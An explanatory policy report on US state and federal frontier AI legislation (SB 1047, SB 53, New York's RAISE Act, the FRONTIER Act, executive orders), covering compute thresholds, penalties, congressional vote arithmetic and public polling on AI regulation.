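# US proposals for AI testing mandates, compute controls and reporting requirements, in the states and in Washington

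## Background on the rules and the bodies that debated them

Since 2023, US lawmakers and officials have been trying to write rules for the most powerful artificial intelligence models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some proposals would require companies to test a model before releasing it. Others would restrict or track the computing power used to build models, or require companies to tell the government about accidents and what their models can do. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for these models, but Congress has not, and presidents have instead used executive orders and voluntary agreements.

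### What the rules apply to

A developer trains an AI model by running huge amounts of text, code and images through a network of numbers and repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the network predicts well. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in computer files. Anyone who has the files can run the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards, so lawmakers worry about theft of the weights as well as misuse of the product.

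Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, also written as FLOP. Most of the US texts set their threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. An advanced AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach the threshold. Twenty thousand chips would need about two months at full speed, though real clusters run well below that. Most of these texts define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training exceeded the threshold. The measure appeals to lawmakers because a company can count operations before anybody knows what the model can do, but compute only roughly tracks ability.

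Most of these texts define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed causes. These typically include help with a biological or chemical weapon, a major cyberattack, and a developer's loss of control over its model. This narrow definition excludes cases such as a chatbot giving one person lethal medical advice, as well as job losses to AI on any scale.

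### Testing, compute controls and reporting

Under a testing rule, someone checks a model for dangerous abilities, usually before release. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed one in the SAFE AI Act. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, would lead a process to test and verify models, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Most of the dispute over testing is about who does it, whether companies can decline, and what happens to a model that does badly.

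Compute controls apply earlier, to the hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips that few firms make, and a government can license their sale as it does with other sensitive goods. For instance, the latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Compute also matters in laws that don't control hardware, since the 10^26 threshold often determines which companies have to test or report.

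Reporting rules require companies to give the government information. A framework written by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, would require developers to promptly report serious safety and security incidents, such as losing control of an autonomous agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own), according to Crowell & Moring. Other proposals call for reports on large training runs or a new model's capabilities, even when nothing has gone wrong.

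### Who makes and enforces the rules

- Congress writes federal law, and most bills start in committee. In the House, Energy and Commerce handles communications and consumer protection law, while Science, Space and Technology oversees federal research and technology programs, as Saxena explained in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee covers much of the same ground. House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking deal with chip exports.
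- In the White House, the president signs or vetoes bills and issues executive orders, which instruct federal agencies and which a later president can revoke.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls.
- State legislatures pass laws that bind companies doing business in their state, unless federal law overrides them.
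- Governors sign or veto those laws. Democrats flipped six governorships in November 2026, for a total of 30, by the count of Lau and colleagues.
- State attorneys general take companies to court. Democrats won that office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in the same elections.

The main steps so far, by name:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
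| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 |
| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act |
| 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 |
| June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 4, 2026 | Two House members release the Great American AI Act draft |
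| July 23, 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
| September 29, 2026 | AI company heads sign an accord at the White House |

The two House members were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They later split their 269-page draft into separate bills, and the FRONTIER Act contains the draft's safety provisions. Saxena dates that bill to July 23, while Crowell & Moring dates it to June, perhaps because the draft came out then. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those who signed the voluntary September accord, according to the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

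### The new Congress and the president's veto

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In the House they have 260 of 435, with two Louisiana races going to runoffs on December 12, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the other bills will have to reintroduce them.

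A simple majority passes a bill in the House. In the Senate most bills need 60 votes to end debate, because a minority can otherwise hold a bill up indefinitely (the filibuster). President Trump can then veto the result. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which comes to 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes. If every Democrat votes yes, the numbers look like this:

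| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | none |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 175 |

The last row assumes that Republicans win both Louisiana runoffs. If Democrats win both, they need 28 Republican votes for an override in the House. Either way, an override is harder in the Senate, where it takes a quarter of the Republicans, than in the House, where it takes about one in six.

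Winning the support of four Republican senators for an AI bill seems attainable. In *The Congress that could decide AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says 60 votes are probably achievable and names Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among the Republicans who have pushed for action. He expects 67 to be very hard at today's level of concern, unless the sponsors weaken the rules until they do little. Wiblin wants much stricter rules, so his doubt about reaching 67 is at least not wishful thinking.

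Some Republicans do side with Democrats on related issues. On November 9 the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from data center costs, according to Crowell & Moring. But that bill had a Republican sponsor, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, and support for it is a poor guide to how senators would vote on a model testing bill that the president opposes. In the House, members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It has more than two dozen members across both parties, according to Lau and colleagues, while overriding a veto would take about 30 Republican votes.

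Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Asked before the election about a Democratic Congress, he said "I'll become Mr. Veto" but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals," according to NPR in *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Deals are most likely on bills that Congress must pass, such as the 12 annual spending bills and the defense bill, because vetoing one leaves part of the government without money. In early December, lawmakers were trying to attach chip export limits to the defense bill. Wiblin suggests using must-pass bills to fund CAISI properly, and points out that committees can hold hearings without the president's signature and make company staff answer under oath about training runs and unpublished safety tests.

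Democrats have not decided who in Congress would handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, their nominee for speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel, and some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. On December 1, Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not taken a position, according to Lau and colleagues.

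### What voters think

Pollsters keep finding majorities for more regulation of AI. How large a majority depends a good deal on the question.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether the government had done "too little," "too much," or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Most (68%) said too little, while 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too little (80% to 58%).

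Republicans and Democrats are closer when pollsters ask them to weigh safety against speed. Gallup found that 80% of adults, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, favored keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. In an Associated Press-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slow." About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important that the government keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But few people want AI stopped, CBS News found in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), partly because most think the country has to stay ahead of China.

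The most detailed figures on testing come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Mandatory safety testing before release had 71% support and 13% opposition, while federal national-security testing had 59% support. Support for required review was lower among voters under 35, at 50%.

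These numbers should be discounted somewhat, because the institute favors caution on AI and drew its respondents from opt-in online panels, whereas Annenberg used a probability-based sample. The institute's highest figure for federal oversight, 78% for mandatory standards against 8% for no regulation, came from a question about standards that would stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, which few people would oppose. The 65% support for required review is probably the better guide, and it is close to Annenberg's 68%.

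Voters are much less sure who should do the regulating. In Annenberg's February and March survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states and 33% were unsure. Fox News, in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a December 2025 poll that offered more options. The technology industry came first at 28%, followed by state governments at 26%, Congress at 24% and the president at 11%, so the three government answers together drew 61%. Most of the AI Policy Institute's respondents would still let states regulate AI, 50% until Congress acts and another 20% indefinitely, while only 16% would bar them from doing so.

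It is harder to say whether any of this moved votes in November. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The law firm Crowell & Moring cites the combined 56% but describes the item as "AI and data centers." CBS News, in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), writes of "AI data centers." The difference matters because a voter angry about a data center and its electricity use has not necessarily formed a view on testing models for bioweapons risk.

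Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI ranked last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1%, Mills reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). Voters may still consider AI a major issue, as they may many others, while naming a different one as the deciding reason. Buchanan's respondents also included AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

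In the CNN Voter Poll, 65% of people who backed a Democratic House candidate in the midterms said AI will mostly hurt society. Roughly half of these voters did not think either party could handle the issue better, according to Scripps News in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory*.

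## Which models and companies are covered

Most US laws and bills on frontier models impose duties only on developers with a model above a compute threshold. A developer's revenue or spending then determines how heavy those duties are.

### How to count the operations

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, using a rule of thumb:

C = 6ND

C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) that process each token, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

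For a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens, C = 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26, just over the usual threshold of 10^26. With 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, C is 9.6 × 10^25, just under it. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and N counts only that fraction. A model with ten trillion parameters that uses one trillion per token therefore has the same C as a model with one trillion in all, if both are trained on the same number of tokens.

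After the initial run, developers usually train a model further. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it towards whatever scored well. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts this later training too. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the initial run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the Act applies, although neither stage alone exceeds 10^26. Without this rule, a company could avoid the Act by stopping the initial run just short of 10^26 and doing the rest of the training afterwards. The 6ND formula gives too low a figure for reinforcement learning, because the model also has to generate the attempts it learns from.

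*California SB 53* (2025), as published in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, has the same counting rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have it too. All four texts apply as soon as a developer has "initiated" the training of a frontier model, so a company can't wait until training ends to work out whether it is a frontier developer.

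A startup that downloads another company's model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and uses 10^23 more to adapt it is probably exempt from SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use," and the startup has used a thousandth of the threshold. The FRONTIER Act is worded more loosely but seems to exempt the startup too. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, explicitly treated an adapted version as a newly covered model if the adaptation took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

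The four texts also apply only to general-purpose models, meaning those trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A model trained only on genetic sequences would probably be exempt, however much computing power its training used. Biden's Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold, but none of the four texts has a similar provision.

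### The tests side by side

The 10^26 figure comes from that order, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. Lawmakers have mostly kept the number since then but have changed the financial threshold that accompanies it.

| Text | Training compute (operations) | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26, or over 10^23 for biological sequence models | None |
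| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Over 10^26 | Training compute cost over $100 million |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Over 10^26 | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Over 10^26 | Same as SB 53 |
| HB 286 (Utah, died in the Senate) | Over 10^26 | Heaviest duties from $500 million a year |
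| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Over 10^26 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending, in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending, in 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue a year, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

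The Utah figures come from Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the last row comes from Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft federal bill and shown it to members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests use totals over three years, so $50 million in revenue over 36 months is about $17 million a year. A company has to meet both tests to enter a higher tier. Every frontier developer must publish reports on new models and report safety incidents, and those in the higher tiers must also have safety frameworks and outside reviewers.

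The House draft from June 2026 had a $50 million revenue floor for every frontier developer, which none of the state laws has, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, objected that a well-funded lab with no revenue could have trained frontier models without having any duties under the bill. Its example is Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which it values at $32 billion. The July bill dropped the floor for the lowest tier. The post treats this as fixing the problem, but it does so only partly, because the higher tiers also require revenue and a lab with none stays in the lowest tier even if it spends $20 billion. In Anthropic's version, where either revenue or spending is enough, the same lab would have the full set of duties.

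Three made-up companies show how differently the tests sort developers:

| Company | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revenue, $2 billion a year on AI research, model at 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Lowest tier | Covered |
| $100 million revenue and $400 million AI spending a year for three years, model at 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Large tier | Exempt |
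| Retailer with $20 billion revenue, $1.5 billion a year on AI research, model at 5 × 10^25 | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

The state laws apply to developers anywhere in the world if people in California, New York or Illinois can use their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

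The FRONTIER Act figures may still change. Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version on November 19, but the full text was not yet out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### A classified benchmark instead

Trump's Executive Order 14409 covers models based on their ability at cyber operations rather than a compute threshold. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring that ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models." The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to set the threshold for coverage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Developers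 can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and participation is voluntary.

A benchmark like this measures something much closer to the danger. Whether a model qualifies would depend on how good it is at breaking into computer networks, regardless of its size. But the benchmark covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might go unnoticed. Researchers at the think tank IAPS also complained that the order doesn't explain which factors will decide coverage, or how much of this the public will learn.

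SB 53 contains a checklist that can be used to compare the two approaches. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria but is harder to verify, since an outsider would need the parameter and token counts, which companies often keep secret. The NSA benchmark is easier to verify because the government can test a finished model itself, but a developer cannot know the answer before training or work it out alone afterwards. That is tolerable in a voluntary program but would be much harder to defend in a law with fines, because companies could break the law without any way to know it applied to them.

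### How many models and companies

Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, according to Crowell & Moring, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Growth from 30 to 200 in three years would mean doubling about every 13 months.

The rules cover fewer companies than models, and the number of companies should grow more slowly, because each leading developer releases several models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms that meet a test of 10^26 operations plus $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix was writing about the June draft, but the three state laws use the same two numbers for their heavier duties. The Canary Institute estimates in its post that the top tier of the FRONTIER Act would also cover roughly five companies. Neither estimate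 covers the FRONTIER Act's two lower tiers, where the difference between the federal and state tests matters most.

Anthropic's compute threshold is ten times lower, so more models exceed it. The proposal would still apply to only a small number of companies because of the money test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It would cover Anthropic and its main competitors but exempt most startups.

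### What happens as training gets more efficient

The most serious objection to a fixed compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Anthropic concedes that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

To see how quickly a threshold could go out of date, suppose that the model from the worked example, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, is just capable enough to be dangerous. Suppose also that the computing needed to match it halves every year, a rate chosen for easy arithmetic.

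| Years from now | Operations needed to match it | Over 10^26? | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 6 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 7.5 × 10^24 | No | No |

Under these assumptions, a developer could build an equally dangerous model below the 10^26 threshold after about three months, and below Anthropic's lower threshold after about three and a half years. If the required compute halved every eight months instead of every year, the three and a half years would shrink to about two years and five months.

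The FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them. In the version before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, and must review every two years whether an increase is warranted. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, also mentions only increases. This is probably meant to stop an appointed official from extending the law to companies that Congress left out.

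There are decent arguments for being able to raise the thresholds. Inflation erodes the dollar thresholds, and cheaper chips will let many more developers reach 10^26 operations. If the projection of 200 models by 2030 is right, most of them will be well behind the leaders, and an agency might prefer to concentrate on the best 20. Defenses could also improve, making capabilities that are dangerous today less harmful later.

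But the bill directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. The bill defines that risk by deaths and damage, regardless of how a model ranks among its competitors. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can help somebody kill more than 50 people, the threshold should be lower under that criterion, but the Under Secretary has no power to lower it. Congress would have to pass another law, with 60 votes in the Senate. A mistaken increase might also be hard to undo, since the bill doesn't specify whether the Under Secretary could repeal it.

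In its post, the Canary Institute asks the sponsors to change the Under Secretary's power to raise the compute threshold into a power to lower it. A power to do either would fit the bill's own criterion better. The June draft was more flexible in one respect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the director of CAISI would have recommended each year from 2028 whether to update the main definitions. California's yearly review can also go in either direction, although the legislature has to act on it.

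Lowering the compute threshold by itself would bring in many small developers, since the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act has no money test. Combining a lower threshold with a money test, as Anthropic does, avoids most of that but would still miss a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply. The California legislature acknowledged this gap in the findings of SB 53, where it wrote that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may require further legislation.

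### Small copies and longer thinking

Developers can also get around the count through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens written by the trillion-parameter model above. By the 6ND formula, this takes 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6% of the threshold. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^25 in total. Even if a regulator counted both, the total would be 2.6 × 10^25 and the small model would remain exempt. It would probably be worse than the large model overall but could come close on the tasks the company chose to copy.

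New York's legislature tried to close this gap. The RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also covered distilled models with similar capabilities if their compute cost exceeded $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Lawmakers dropped the provision on distilled models when they amended the law to align it with California's, which left a loophole for those models.

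The definitions above also exclude the computing used to run a model. Developers can make a model more capable by letting it reason longer before it answers. Writing out a million tokens of reasoning takes a trillion-parameter model about 2 × 10^18 operations per problem. Two customers could therefore get very different abilities out of the same model, depending on how much they pay to run it. This omission is partly offset because the FRONTIER Act and the three state laws do count the reinforcement learning that teaches models to make good use of long reasoning.

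Supporters of compute thresholds can accept all of this and still want to keep them as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses 10^26 has to look into whether it is dangerous and publish something about it, which costs a large company little if the model proves harmless. This is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to examine.

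### Regulating companies instead of models

Another way to deal with those models is to regulate companies. If a developer spends billions of dollars a year on AI research, a law could cover everything it builds, including distilled models, models that run for a long time on each problem, and systems it uses only internally. The developer would gain nothing by keeping a training run under 10^26 operations. Spending is also easier to audit than operations, since companies already keep accounts.

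The money tests in the table all apply on top of a compute threshold, so a company that spent $10 billion on models that each stayed under the threshold would have no duties. The FRONTIER Act prevents some accounting tricks by combining the revenue and spending of affiliated companies and counting AI spending however a company books it.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, has proposed a framework for a National AI Charter Act that would regulate companies directly. Congress would decide whether any AI company valued at $1 billion or more could do business, and a new federal authority would issue charters to smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework doesn't define "AI company," so it's unclear whether a bank that builds its own fraud detector or a shop that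 adds a chatbot to its website would need a charter.

A spending test would solve much of that problem, because few companies spend $1 billion a year on AI research. It makes most sense as an alternative trigger, so that the law covers developers that either train a very large model or spend a very large amount. That would cover the big developers' smaller models while keeping the compute threshold for newcomers. It would not cover cheap, dangerous models from small companies, which would require some kind of capability test.

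## State laws on published safety plans and release reports

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois share the same basic requirements. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and issue a report with each new model. California adopted this approach after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

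### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill, and both chambers passed it in late August 2024. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), a developer's duties started before training. It would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by highly skilled attackers
- be able to shut down the training run, the model and any copies it controlled
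- write a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown
- put senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol
- publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request

Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

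The bill set no test score that would make a risk unreasonable. The developer would have made that judgment first, and a court could have overruled it if the attorney general sued. To decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have looked at the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with competitors' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

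If a violation harmed people or property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $500 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $50 million and $150 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders, and developers could not have used contracts to shift their liability to customers.

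### Supporters and opponents

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, supported the bill, according to LAist. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) listed Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, and Rob Keele, head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI, among the signers of a letter of support. Musk also backed the bill, Fortune (2024) reported. After lawmakers amended it that August, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, but the company still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting requirements, according to Fortune.

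OpenAI, Meta, Google and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, as did two leading San Francisco Democrats, Representative Nancy Pelosi and Mayor London Breed. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter warning that its "vague language" could "kill California tech." Opponents also argued that the cost of the testing rules could cripple startups, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

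The cost argument was weak on direct costs, because the bill's cost thresholds exempted all but very expensive models. But many startups build on models that larger companies give away, and they could have been harmed if fear of liability had led those companies to stop.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

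But he agreed with Wiener on several points. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences, and that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's objection that SB 1047 gave false security by ignoring small models is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, because SB 53 also applies only to the largest models. The more important difference between the bills is in what they require, since SB 53 neither bans risky releases nor imposes liability for harm.

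Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions and that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public." SB 53 later dealt with part of that complaint by making companies' own commitments binding.

### How SB 53 works

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch."

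SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) takes a large frontier developer through these steps:

1. **Write a safety framework.** It must describe how the company approaches ten topics. They include how it decides that a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a model, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft.
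2. **Publish it** on the company's website. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it has to describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years.
3. **Follow it.** Breaking the framework is a violation of the law even if nobody gets hurt.
4. **Keep it current.** The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
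5. **Issue a transparency report** before or at the moment of releasing a new or substantially modified model. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else the company did to follow its framework.

Smaller frontier developers skip the first four steps and publish a much simpler report with seven items, including the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A model card or system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a model, counts as the report if it contains the required information.

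The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Nobody in government reviews the framework or the report before release, and the company can publish the report at the same time as the model. SB 53 requires companies to tell the state about safety incidents and risks from internal use, and it protects whistleblowers, but none of these rules requires state approval before a release.

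### No pass mark

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own safety framework but sets no minimum for what the framework must promise. Suppose company A's framework rules out releasing any model that gives a novice substantial help with making a pathogen, unless outside experts have failed to break the model's safeguards. Company B's framework requires senior managers to review the test results and decide whether to release the model. If both companies release such a model without outside testing, company A has broken the law, but company B has complied as long as its managers held the review and it reported the results accurately.

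Company A is in trouble only because it promised more. This gives lawyers at every company a reason to replace "will" with "may" and a specific test with "appropriate mitigations." Customers, investors and journalists can read and compare the frameworks, which puts some pressure on companies to make firm, specific commitments. But the law adds little to that pressure beyond the list of ten topics.

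A company can also withdraw a promise. If company A deletes its outside-testing rule on March 1 and releases the model without outside testing on March 2, it has until March 31 to publish the change and its reasons. This is probably lawful, although the attorney general could argue that the published version binds the company until it posts a new one. The release report must still disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, so readers would learn on March 2 that nobody outside the company had tested the model, even if they had to wait for an explanation.

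SB 53 requires companies to publish a summary of the risk assessment for each new model. The earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required them to keep detailed test records and send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance, but not to publish such a summary.

### Penalties in California

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and not following the framework. A California Legislature analysis lists several late changes to the bill, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million and the exemption for good-faith statements. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

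The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the law's $500 million revenue threshold. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The attorney general could seek more by counting several violations, but the law doesn't specify how to count them. For instance, a framework that stays unpublished for 100 days could count as one violation or 100.

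The penalty section also leaves a gap by covering only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that releases a frontier model without a report, or lies about the catastrophic risk the model poses, violates SB 53 but faces no fine under it. New York and Illinois wrote their main penalty sections the same way.

### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York's legislature started with a bill closer to SB 1047. The version it passed in mid-2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a large developer to have a written safety and security protocol before releasing a frontier model. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the tests, and implement safeguards. It could not release a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the act defined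 as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from listed causes. The attorney general could seek a court order, or penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

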